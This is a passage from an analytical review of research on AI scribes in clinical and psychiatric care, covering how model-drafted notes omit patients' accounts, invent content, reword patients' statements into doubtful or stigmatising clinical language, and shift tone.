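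The team turned these answers into a written guideline, which eight clinicians used to write reference summaries of 88 real consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The recordings came from an American trial of shared decision-making. The team left out consultations where the doctor worked through a decision aid step by step, since these gave patients little room to talk about anything else. Two clinicians summarised each consultation independently and agreed on 92% of the patient-centred elements.

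The team used 16 of the consultations to develop a prompt that followed the same guideline, which meant explicitly asking the models for patient-centred material. Five open models then summarised the other 72: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. All are small, with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team chose models that could run on the institution's own computers because the institution's rules prohibited sending the recordings to an outside company.

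Llama-3.1-8B came closest to the human summaries when the prompt included three examples, but it still scored only 0.206 on a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and 0.683 on BERTScore. Neither score measures what was missing, so two reviewers compared the best model's summaries with the human ones without knowing which was which. They rated each pair from −5 (strongly favouring the human summary) to +5 (strongly favouring the model's).

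| What the reviewers compared | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Patient-centredness | −4.0 |
| Correctness | −2.5 |
| Completeness | −0.6 |
| Fluency | −0.6 |
| Conciseness | +0.6 |

The model lost points on correctness partly because it invented procedures and medicines, and on patient-centredness mostly because it left things out. The average transcript contained 3.6 patient-centred domains, while the average AI summary contained 0.8. Thirty-five of the 72 summaries contained none, although only one of the consultations had none.

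The reviewers rated the model's summaries almost as complete as the human ones, even though the model left out most of what patients had said about their lives. A hospital that tested an AI scribe for completeness but not for patient-centredness could easily miss this loss.

The results also complicate the billing explanation. None of the five models were trained specifically on clinical summaries from health records, yet even the best dropped the patient's side of the conversation. The paper suggests that biomedical content dominates the models' training data more generally. That may be right, but the experiment did not vary the training data, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that small models are bad at following a long and demanding prompt.

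The study also can't show that AI summaries omit more than doctors' ordinary notes do. The clinicians who wrote the human summaries followed a guideline on what to look for. The team deliberately excluded the doctors' original notes because these focus on biomedical matters, and the model might have done much better in a comparison with them. The two reviewers had also helped conceive the study, and it is hard to keep reviewers from knowing which summary is which when only one describes the patient's daily life.

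### From cardiology to psychiatry

A cardiologist can write a medically adequate note about atrial fibrillation without mentioning that the patient looks after a parent. In psychiatry, that fact may be part of why the patient came. Psychiatric templates have headings for social and family history, so a summariser would probably keep more of this material than it did in the cardiology consultations, though anything it dropped would matter more. The gap between 3.6 and 0.8 domains should therefore not be used as an estimate for psychiatry. The narrower finding that small models can leave out most of a patient's circumstances, even when prompted to include them, still applies. Psychiatric services that want to keep recordings on their own computers may be drawn to models of that size.

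*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on simulated patients built from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. The study had each model conduct the whole encounter, from interview to treatment plan, and compared its notes with the original records. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the best model in the cardiology study, scored 10% on the note. GPT-5.5 scored 45% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 56%, while medical trainees scored 83% and experts 89%.

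Larger models evidently do better, but these scores do not measure summarising alone, because a model that never asked about a bereavement could not put it in the note. Poor interviewing probably does not fully explain the low note scores, since GPT-5.5 scored much higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the interview (69% against 31%) but lower on the note. The notes were also scored against a hospital record that a clinician had already condensed, so a model could match it perfectly and still leave out what the original patient most wanted to say.

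### Omissions in everyday use

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in routine care. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports what the physicians found when they reviewed 356 of their own drafts. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 64 notes (18%). Invented content affected 11.5%, and material from the conversation that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person affected 9.3%.

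The physicians considered most of the omissions minor. They gave 28 of the 64 a score of 1 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm, for lapses such as not mentioning a discussion of supplements. Seven omissions scored 4 or 5. In one of these, the draft left out what the patient said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Counting errors of every kind, 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

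These figures are reassuring about safety, with some reservations. Most of the physicians reviewed fewer drafts than the 20 they had agreed to, all had volunteered for the pilot, and none was a psychiatrist. They usually worked from memory a few hours after the visit. The main reservation is that the survey counted information as omitted only if the physician would have included it when writing the note without AI. It therefore did not count a patient's explanation as missing if the doctor would have left it out too.

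The standard in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is stricter: the note must preserve the facts established in the transcript. In a companion study, three commercial scribes processed the same 142 consultations, and 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes contained at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Fox and colleagues also cite three earlier audits by human reviewers, in which omissions accounted for 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

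Omission rates also depend on whether they are measured per sentence or per note. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.5%. The rate per note could be much higher, because a note contains many sentences and a single omission is enough for it to count.

The draft of the invented note leaves out the patient's statements that the tablets made them feel they were watching their life on telly and that they had told the last doctor. A check against the transcript would find two missing facts. Under the Davis definition, there might be two omissions, one or none, depending on the psychiatrist's habits. But the reason for stopping points to a possible side effect, which a different drug or dose might solve, and without it the next reader has to guess why the patient is "non-compliant". The earlier complaint would have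 given that reader reason to check the old notes and ask what the last doctor did about it.

Doctors leave things out as well. Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often use as the standard for judging AI. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies of all grades. Some of these gaps would be deliberate, since a good note is concise. RT Magazine describes a direct comparison in which the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The AI scribes' notes were consistently of lower quality, but that result concerns overall quality and does not show whether AI scribes or clinicians omit more of the patient's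 account.

Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards. Hospitals and vendors increasingly use a second language model to check the first one's notes. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often the checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would score 0.5. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the checker to examine. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

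Human reviewers may be less prone to this blind spot. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues mention, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But physicians can only catch omissions if they check the notes, and at Davis, 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) had no edits.

### What never reaches the transcript

Some of what a patient conveys never reaches the summariser. In September 2026, University of Edinburgh researchers Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell published a literature review on AI scribes. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), they searched three databases that March, screened 1,333 results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies.

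Their main conclusion is that the note strips out the social side of a consultation, including the patient's narrative, values, concerns and experience of illness. It also omits the small talk at the start of a visit, though a clinician can learn a good deal from it. An audio recording does not capture gestures, facial expressions or movements, and the transcript does not show a silence that might signal hesitation. Speech recognition often drops or garbles sounds such as "um" and "uh-huh", which can convey uncertainty or emotion.

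The review is a better guide to what might go wrong than to how often it does. By its own account, its analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, and it did not include a search of preprints. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate these tools, lists the preservation of narrative among the things that evaluations have neglected. It likewise presents harm from the loss of narrative as a hypothesis to test.

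For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in and around Toronto who had used AI scribes, and 14 described notes that lacked information nobody had said aloud. One doctor had talked to a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew the patient had metastatic cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it wasn't in the note. Doctors and patients who know each other better can leave more unsaid, so a scribe that works only from the conversation will miss more of what they both know.

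A scribe can help a clinician notice things it cannot record. One of the actors in Dubai, who was playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at her dress during the interviews. She reported that the psychiatrists noticed this immediately when they used the scribe but took longer when they were typing. The comparison is weak because the interviews with the scribe always came second. The psychiatrist also still had to mention the picking aloud for it to appear in the draft. One psychiatrist had begun telling patients that they were fidgeting so that the scribe would record it.

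The same group was pleased that the scribe left out jokes and words of comfort, including an exchange in which a clinician consoled a crying patient. Bokhari and colleagues agree that this was appropriate. It often will be, since few patients want their records to mention every time they cried. But a scribe that leaves out the consolation could also leave out why the patient was crying, which may be the most important thing they said that day.

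### What patients hold back from a recording

Patients also leave things out themselves. In testimonial smothering, speakers hold back what they expect the listener not to understand. This can happen without AI, but being recorded gives patients more reasons to hold back.

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already experienced an AI scribe. Most (63.1%) said the scribe would not change their behaviour during a routine physical examination. But 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves when talking about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. The consent rate was 81.6% after a brief description of the technology and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved.

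The survey asked hypothetical questions, and people don't always do what they say they would. The respondents were also young, with a mean age of 37, and most had degrees. People who fear detention or the loss of their children might hold back more than these respondents said they would, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors thought that a scribe had made certain patients reconsider what to disclose. One patient asked his doctor not to record a sensitive matter even after the doctor had promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient objected less to having his data stored than to having someone else form an opinion of him and write it down.

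*Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* describes a clinician who expected patients with eating disorders to be less open when recorded. The clinician at first chose carefully whom to ask, but found that recording was no barrier. Another clinician planned not to use the scribe with patients whose delusions involve people listening through devices. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports a survey that one academic medical centre ran before introducing a scribe. One respondent hoped for better information about their symptoms, with "nothing missed".

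Using a scribe might also lead patients to disclose more overall. A psychiatrist in Dubai found time to ask about past trauma when using one, and a doctor in Toronto said that mental health patients felt more heard when nobody was typing. None of these studies compared what patients disclosed with and without a scribe, so the overall effect is unknown.

The epocrates summary of the Edinburgh review, *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), advises clinicians to offer to switch the scribe off for sensitive topics and write those parts by hand. Some of the Toronto doctors already avoid mentioning a scribe when they expect a difficult appointment. This is considerate, but it also affects which conversations are studied. The physicians at Davis could choose when to use their scribe, and if they chose similarly, the 18% omission rate comes disproportionately from easier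 conversations.

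## How patients' words are turned into clinical vocabulary

The software usually rewords the parts of a patient's account that it includes in a note. Clinicians also reword what patients tell them, so a fair judgement of the software's wording has to start with the clinicians' wording.

### Reporting verbs, quotation marks and labels

Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, sort the verbs clinicians commonly use to record patients' statements by whether they suggest doubt. "Reports", "states" and "denies" attribute the statement to the patient and leave open whether it is true. "Claims" and "believes" also hint that the clinician is not convinced.

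Lee and colleagues suggest more neutral wording, mostly by dropping the reporting verb. "The patient claims she took her insulin" becomes "the patient took her insulin". This removes the doubt, but it no longer shows that the clinician has only the patient's word. Another of their examples changes "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" to "Patient does not have active hepatitis", which turns the patient's opinion into a medical finding. A plain "says" or "reports" seems safer when a note must show who said what, even though Lee and colleagues count both as language of doubt.

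"Denies" is harder to defend, because clinicians use it for any symptom patients say they do not have, while outside medicine people mostly deny accusations. In the BMJ analysis *Presenting complaint* (2022), Cox and Fritz argue that such wording casts doubt on patients and damages their relationship with the clinician. *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (Axios, 2022) repeats their quote from a patient who objected to a doctor's notes: "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them."

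Quotation marks can signal disbelief too. *Testimonial Injustice* (2021) gives the example of a patient who "had a 'reaction' to the medication". *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021), a study of 600 notes by 138 physicians at an American internal medicine clinic, gives more examples of quotation marks that affect how a patient comes across. One physician wrote that a patient took albuterol, an asthma drug, for "chronic bronchitis". The quotation marks suggest that the diagnosis is doubtful and that the patient is wrong about her own illness. Another physician quoted a patient as saying that a bandage had got "a li'l wet", which conveys the patient's social background without adding any information about the wound.

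The obvious way to keep patients' own words in notes is to quote them, but some readers will take the quotation marks as a sneer.

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) treats the label "noncompliant" as stigmatising because it holds patients responsible for their illness. Park and colleagues found that some physicians recorded the same behaviour without blame by including the reason: "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated." The patient in the running example gave the same kind of reason. A note saying that the patient stopped the tablets in March because they made life feel like television would be only slightly longer than "Non-compliant with medication".

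Professionals also reword patients' statements aloud. Charles Antaki and other conversation analysts have studied how therapists restate what a client has just said in a form that suits the therapy. Similar rewording can end up in the written record. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency department assessments, mentions a woman whose suicide attempt was called "impulsive" in the professional account, although she did not agree. According to the paper, such changes in medical files are likely to go mostly uncontested.

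### How often clinicians write this way

Three large American studies have counted this kind of language and reached very different totals. Lee and colleagues searched admission notes from three hospitals for 13 words and phrases, including "reports" and "denies". Himmelstein and colleagues searched admission notes from one medical centre for words that published guidelines on diabetes, substance use and pain advise against.

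Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, use the strictest definition of language that casts doubt on patients. For *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, they trained a language model to take context into account. "He insists he has stopped drinking" counts because it suggests he may be lying, but "He insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not, because it makes him sound demanding rather than dishonest. They excluded quotation marks and verbs such as "says" because clinicians often use them without doubting the patient.

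| Study | Notes | What counted | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 | Any verb or phrase that distances the writer from the patient's statement | 71.0% |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 | Stigmatising words from published guidelines | 2.5% |
| Beach and colleagues | 13,065,081 | Explicit doubt about the patient's honesty or ability to give a history | 0.82% |

Differences in definition explain most of the gap. In the notes Lee and colleagues studied, "denies" appeared in 42.1% and "reports" in 42.0%, but "claims" in only 0.27%. Clinicians therefore routinely attribute statements to the patient without vouching for them in most notes, and openly question them in about one in a hundred.

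The middle figure is the least certain. Himmelstein and colleagues counted 1,197 notes with stigmatising language, yet their table of words records 1,293 uses of "refused", 5,768 of "abuse" and 25,899 of "failure". That many words could hardly fit into so few notes, so the 2.5% must come from a narrower count than the table suggests. "Noncompliant" and "noncompliance" together appeared 635 times.

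All three studies found more of this language in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. After adjusting for other differences, Lee and colleagues found 21% higher odds, and Beach and colleagues found 29% higher odds. The gap at Johns Hopkins was widest, with 50% higher odds, for phrases such as "poor historian", which clinicians use for a patient who gives a confused or incomplete history. *Testimonial Injustice*, an earlier study by Beach's group, also compared women with men. Notes about women had 22% higher odds of containing a quotation, but did not differ in words of judgement or in verbs like "says".

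Beach and colleagues object to the label "poor historian" because it casts doubt on the patient's whole account. They suggest writing instead that the patient "is uncertain of some details", which limits the doubt to what the clinician noticed. They accept that a clinician sometimes has good reason to record doubt, and they do not infer that any particular clinician was biased.

Their notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology, so the 0.82% figure is weak evidence about psychiatry. But the team had to adjust for severe mental illness because that diagnosis was associated with terms used to question credibility.

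### "Denies" and "does not endorse"

Psychiatrists sometimes choose reporting verbs very carefully, especially when writing about suicide. Roth and Ayers compare two sentences that a layperson might think mean the same thing. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked directly and the patient said no. "Patient does not endorse suicidal ideation," where "endorse" means to say that one has a symptom, shows that the clinician considered the risk but doesn't specify whether anyone asked. A psychiatrist might prefer the second sentence if, for example, the patient's safety had already been assessed in another way and a direct question was not the priority that day.

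An AI scribe is poorly suited to decide what a note should say about suicide when nobody mentioned it. Roth and Ayers expect the draft to leave the subject out, because the software documents what people said, while clinicians also document what they themselves considered. The psychiatrist then has to notice the omission, which is harder than writing the sentence.

They describe a similar problem with diagnoses. A psychiatrist may deliberately write "cluster B traits" (features of a group of personality disorders) instead of "borderline personality disorder", perhaps because the patient is still coming to terms with the idea or the clinical picture may still change. If the AI draft substitutes the more exact term, nothing marks the change, and the psychiatrist can catch it only by remembering a decision they never spoke aloud.

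Roth and Ayers are right that these distinctions matter to the writer, but it is less clear that readers understand them. The vagueness of "does not endorse" preserves the psychiatrist's discretion, but a colleague cannot tell from it whether anyone asked about suicide. Roth and Ayers themselves warn that flexible wording does not excuse a flexible safety assessment. The phrase is also an odd record of the patient's account, since it can describe patients as not saying something they had no opportunity to say. Lee and colleagues list "endorses" among their doubtful verbs and found it in 11.8% of notes.

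In the invented draft, the patient "denies intent". The patient actually said "I'd never do anything", straight after mentioning the thoughts. The clinical wording is accurate enough about the risk, but a reader will picture a question and a denial, when the patient volunteered both the worrying thought and the reassurance.

### Whether the clinician or the model does the rewording

A final note combines the AI scribe's work with the clinician's, and the draft is needed to tell them apart. The University of California, Irvine has kept the drafts from its outpatient clinics, which began trying two commercial AI scribes in late 2023. Researchers there have compared thousands of draft sections with the versions that clinicians signed.

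In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 note sections from 34,726 visits, as drafted by the AI scribe Abridge, with the final versions signed by 241 clinicians. They used a dictionary of 71,386 entries that matched lay terms with clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", and counted both kinds of term in each draft and final section. They also looked for confirmed swaps, in which a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical partner appeared there for the first time.

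Clinicians cut lay and clinical terms almost equally when they edited the drafts. Lay terms fell by 28.1%, from about 3.81 million to 2.74 million, and clinical terms fell by 29.1%, from about 4.51 million to 3.20 million. Lay terms therefore made up 45.8% of matched terms in the drafts and 46.1% in the final notes. These counts do not support the paper's conclusion that editing consistently moves notes from conversational phrasing towards standard clinical terms.

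Confirmed swaps were rare. Cho and colleagues found 7,576 and report this as 1.2% of all deletions of lay terms, but the deletions they list for the four section types total about 1.02 million, which would make it 0.7%. The most common swaps, "therapy" to "treatment" (99 sections) and "medication" to "drug" (96), were hardly translations. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in ten sections, and "brittle bones" became "osteoporosis" in one.

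The evidence fits Cho and colleagues' conclusion less well than it fits their discussion, which describes clinicians as compressing and organising the draft, not simply translating it. Clinicians did add more clinical terms than lay ones, but the difference was small (5.0 to 4.5 per section in the history and 9.2 to 8.3 in the assessment and plan). In addition, 59% of the swaps were in the assessment and plan, where clinicians mostly record their own reasoning. The method could miss some swaps, however. If the draft already contained "hypertension" and the clinician only deleted "high blood pressure", it did not count as a swap, and a dictionary cannot recognise a swap for something as individual as "watching my life on telly".

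Clinicians may also have cut less from the drafts than it appears. In a companion paper from Irvine, which excluded sections that clinicians had emptied, final sections were slightly longer than the drafts (an average of 209.5 words against 205.4). Cho and colleagues describe no such exclusion, so some of the lost terms may come from emptied sections.

Clinicians also differed in how much they edited the drafts. Of the 207 who had signed enough sections to be classified, 28 rewrote drafts heavily and four changed nothing. Whether a patient's phrasing stays in the note may therefore depend on which clinician signs it.

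If clinicians seldom translate lay terms while editing, the model may already have done so. The drafts contained more clinical terms than lay ones before any clinician edited them. But doctors also use clinical terms during appointments, so some of those terms may have come from them. The Irvine comparisons start with the draft and don't include the transcript, so they can't show how much the model translated.

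### The doubt and blame that editing adds

In the companion paper, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections from both scribes being tested for 251 terms that earlier researchers had classed as stigmatising. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Editing removed 4,014 such terms and added 7,253.

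The 21.4% comes from a much broader word list than the human figures of 2.5% and 0.82%, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. "Control" and "believes" make up just over half of all the hits in the drafts. "Control" is usually harmless when it refers to blood pressure or pain, and "failure", the fourth most common hit, will often be part of "heart failure". The search matched words without considering their context, so it cannot show whether AI drafts are more or less stigmatising than notes that clinicians write unaided.

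The change between draft and final version is more informative, because the same list applies to both. These are some of the words that moved most, or that matter most to a patient's account:

| Word | Times editing removed it | Times editing added it |
|---|---|---|
| states | 67 | 1,176 |
| apparently | 8 or fewer | 853 |
| declined | 229 | 593 |
| uncontrolled | 96 | 333 |
| refused | 12 | 109 |
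| believes | 619 | 481 |
| unsure | 474 | 252 |

"States" and "apparently" make up more than a quarter of what clinicians added when editing. Neither word is insulting, but both distance the writer from the patient, and "apparently" also hints at scepticism. Clinicians also added a few phrases that are plainly about credibility, including "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times.

The model more often distanced its drafts from patients' claims with "believes" (3,440 uses) than with "states" (360). In Lee and colleagues' hospital notes, which clinicians wrote, "states" was about thirty times as common as "believes". The drafts were outpatient sections and the hospital notes were admission notes, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, an AI draft is more likely than a clinician's note to present a patient's explanation of their own illness as a belief rather than a statement.

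Some of the added words probably came with new information. A doctor who has seen the blood results, for example, may have good reason to write "uncontrolled" about someone's diabetes. Zhou and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases from changes of tone, and they did not examine whether the additions affected some patients more than others. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that clinicians' review makes drafts safer. Hospitals rely on clinicians to remove what is wrong, but at Irvine their review added more words from the stigma list than it removed.

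A third Irvine paper, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), covers hedges, which are words such as "likely" or "possibly" that make a statement less definite. The researchers compared 62,811 pairs of sections, focusing on passages that clinicians had rewritten rather than deleted or added. Rewriting removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, making 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. This overall shift toward tentative wording fits with earlier interviews in which clinicians said that they "tend to hedge more in medicine", partly for legal protection.

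The effect is weaker than it seems because the rewritten passages also got longer. In sections that contained a hedge before or after editing, the average length rose from 12.8 words to 19.8. These passages had 5.5 hedges per hundred words before editing and 5.3 afterwards, so clinicians wrote more but did not hedge at a higher rate. The list of hedges also includes ordinary words such as "or" and "if", and it has 386 terms that signal uncertainty but only 46 that signal certainty, so almost any added text will tend to score as less certain.

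Direct word swaps are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, and none of the ten most frequent changes goes in the opposite direction. This is consistent with what the researchers say, but 91 swaps are very few for a collection of that size.

How a hedge affects the patient's account depends on what it qualifies. "Possibly depressed" would leave room for the view of the patient in the example, who says they are worn out and not depressed, while "apparently told the last doctor" would cast doubt on something the patient was in a position to know. Counting words cannot distinguish these uses. None of the three Irvine papers reports psychiatry separately, although much more of a psychiatric note depends on whose statement the writer is doubting.

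### Translation in simulated psychiatric consultations

The closest look at this in psychiatry comes from eight psychiatrists in Dubai who tried an AI scribe on actors playing patients. They liked its vocabulary. When one asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", which the psychiatrist called "a very good interpretation of the psychiatric terms". A clinician could talk to patients in plain language and still get a note that met professional standards.

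Bokhari and colleagues describe the example inconsistently. They first warn that "denied auditory hallucinations" may suggest that the clinician explicitly assessed the symptom, when nobody had asked in that form or perhaps at all. Later in the paper, they call the translation accurate and "without losing meaning". The warning is the better reading. "Voices" leaves open what the experience is, while "hallucinations" means it isn't real. The difference matters little when a patient reports no voices, but some patients who do hear them will have their own understanding of the experience, and the note will have replaced it before anyone discussed it.

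One of the psychiatrists worried that a system that did not learn individual styles would make every physician sound the same. Another remark from the psychiatrists, that ten people with depression are ten different people, also applies to notes. If a scribe turns ten descriptions of despair into "low mood", a colleague reading the notes can no longer see most of what distinguished the patients.

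This was a single discussion of about an hour among people who had just used the technology for the first time. Nobody systematically checked the translations against what the actors had said, so the psychiatrists' approval shows only that the terms sounded right to them. The team collected the actors' views separately, but the actors were not patients reading about themselves.

Lyrebird Health, an Australian company that sells an AI scribe, states in *Clinician and patient perspectives on ambient AI in psychiatry* (2026) that it funded the study, which it describes as independent. The journal paper describes the scribe without naming the product. The company's summary discloses the use of actors and the invented findings in the drafts. It also reports that clinicians valued the translation into psychiatric terminology, but omits the researchers' warning about "denied".

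### What clinical terms are good for

Notes still need clinical terms, which let a colleague in a hurry find what matters and mean roughly the same thing to everyone trained to use them. These terms can also help patients, as learning the term "postnatal depression" helped the woman in Fricker's example.

The term "passive suicidal ideation" shows how clinical vocabulary can protect a patient. The patient in the example said, "Some nights I think everyone would sleep better if I wasn't here, but I'd never do anything." A busy reader could mistake this for exhaustion from looking after a parent. The clinical term prevents that by identifying the remark as a suicidal thought without a plan, so a doctor on the night shift knows to ask about it again. A summariser that kept the original sentence out of respect for the patient's voice, but left out the term, could make the patient less safe.

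The clinical term leaves out the mention of nights and the idea that the family would be better off, which is a clue to what the patient feels guilty about and what might help. It also removes the ambiguity in "if I wasn't here", which might mean dead or might mean living somewhere else and no longer responsible for Mum. The cautious reading is the right one to act on, but somebody should ask what the patient meant, and the term gives no sign that this is still unclear. A note with room for both could give the term first and then the patient's sentence, introduced by a plain "said".

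"Non-compliant" has no comparable defence. People stop taking tablets for many reasons, and each calls for a different response, so the label doesn't help a colleague decide what to do. Replacing "stopped the tablets in March" with "non-compliant" adds only blame and loses the date.

The draft uses professional language for the patient's failure to take the tablets, but not for the effect the tablets may have had. It also lacks a clinical term that might have helped. A psychiatrist could recognise "watching my life on telly" as a possible description of depersonalisation, the sense of observing oneself from outside. If the note had included that word, even with a question mark, the next prescriber would have had a symptom to investigate.

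## How summaries change tone and emphasis, and for whom

A summary can keep a patient's facts and word them fairly, yet still make the patient sound calmer, more hopeful or more to blame than they did in their own account. Reframing means this kind of change in emphasis, tone, blame or interpretation. Researchers have measured it mostly in summaries of product reviews, news and research interviews, which are easier to obtain than recordings of psychiatric appointments. The best evidence on whether summaries describe some people differently from others comes from English social care records.

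### Counting changes of tone

The simplest measure is the framing-change fraction. A classifier labels each source text positive, neutral or negative, then labels its summary in the same way. The fraction is the share of texts for which the two labels differ:

> framing-change fraction = number of texts whose label changed ÷ total number of texts

Suppose a clinic summarises ten patients' accounts, of which six are negative, three neutral and one positive. In the summaries, two of the negative accounts become neutral, one neutral account becomes negative, and the other seven don't change. The framing-change fraction is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, but the number of negative texts falls only from six to five because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The fraction measures how often the tone changed, but not in which direction.

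It also misses any change that doesn't alter the label. In the running example, the patient's account is negative, and so is the draft, "Non-compliant with medication. Low mood, caregiver stress." The pair would count as unchanged, although the draft has moved the blame from the tablets to the patient.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, calculated the fraction for four models. Each model summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

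| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.86% is the plain average of these eight rates. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Nearly all the changes in tone were to or from neutral. In the interviews, between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative source neutral, depending on the model, and between 7.3% and 8.6% turned a neutral source negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. At most 4.0% of the review summaries and less than 1% of the interview summaries reversed the tone, from positive to negative or vice versa. A summariser that behaved like this with patients would seldom turn a complaint into praise, but would more often make a distressed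 account sound matter-of-fact.

The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and in a check of 500 reviews it matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabeled 8% of the sources and 8% of the summaries, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary had changed anything. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too, but the lower rates in the table could still contain a good deal of noise. The paper's own example is debatable. A customer praises a tablet at some length, then complains about its storage and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative, but a reader could easily think both were negative.

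Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis by comparing each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source. On average, 5.94% of summaries were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This share is small, but such a tilt would matter to a patient who takes ten minutes to bring up the hardest subject.

### Asking the model to keep the tone

Alessa and colleagues tested 15 methods aimed at tone or coverage, including telling the summariser not to change the tone. (The paper's other three methods addressed false answers to factual questions.) They tried each of the 15 with the three open models on both sets of texts, which gives 90 combinations. The framing-change fraction fell in only 27 of these. Fifteen of the 27 were Phi-3-mini on product reviews, where the starting rate was unusually high and every method helped.

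Models responded very differently to a plain instruction to be an unbiased summariser, preserve the original sentiment and not omit the middle. It cut Phi-3-mini's rate on reviews from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. Llama-3-8B's rate changed by less than one percentage point on either set of texts.

Llama-3-8B did best on reviews with a method that makes negative words less likely as the model writes. This lowered the rate from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference well within the likely error of the labels. The method would also be a poor choice for psychiatry, where a word such as "hopeless" may be the most important one in a patient's account.

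Another method split the text into three parts and gave each an equal share of the summary's length. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the summaries then matched all parts of the source more closely, but the framing-change fraction rose slightly, to 15.1%. Better coverage therefore does not guarantee that a summary keeps the speaker's framing. A vendor that adds a line about tone to its prompt would have to test it on its own model, because the same line can improve one model's summaries and worsen another's.

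### Accurate summaries with a slant

Tone is only one part of framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) counts a summary as framed if it presents events through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by stressing some facts over others, using evaluative words or assigning responsibility. One example concerns a study of meat sold in South Africa. Both summaries were compatible with the facts, but the human-written one reported that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary reported that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

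Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark contains 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles by 27 systems, ranging from older models such as BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. Each system had to compress a whole article into a very short summary, so it had to choose what to put first. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had voted "framed" and in 16.3% of those voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the framing rates for all 27 systems.

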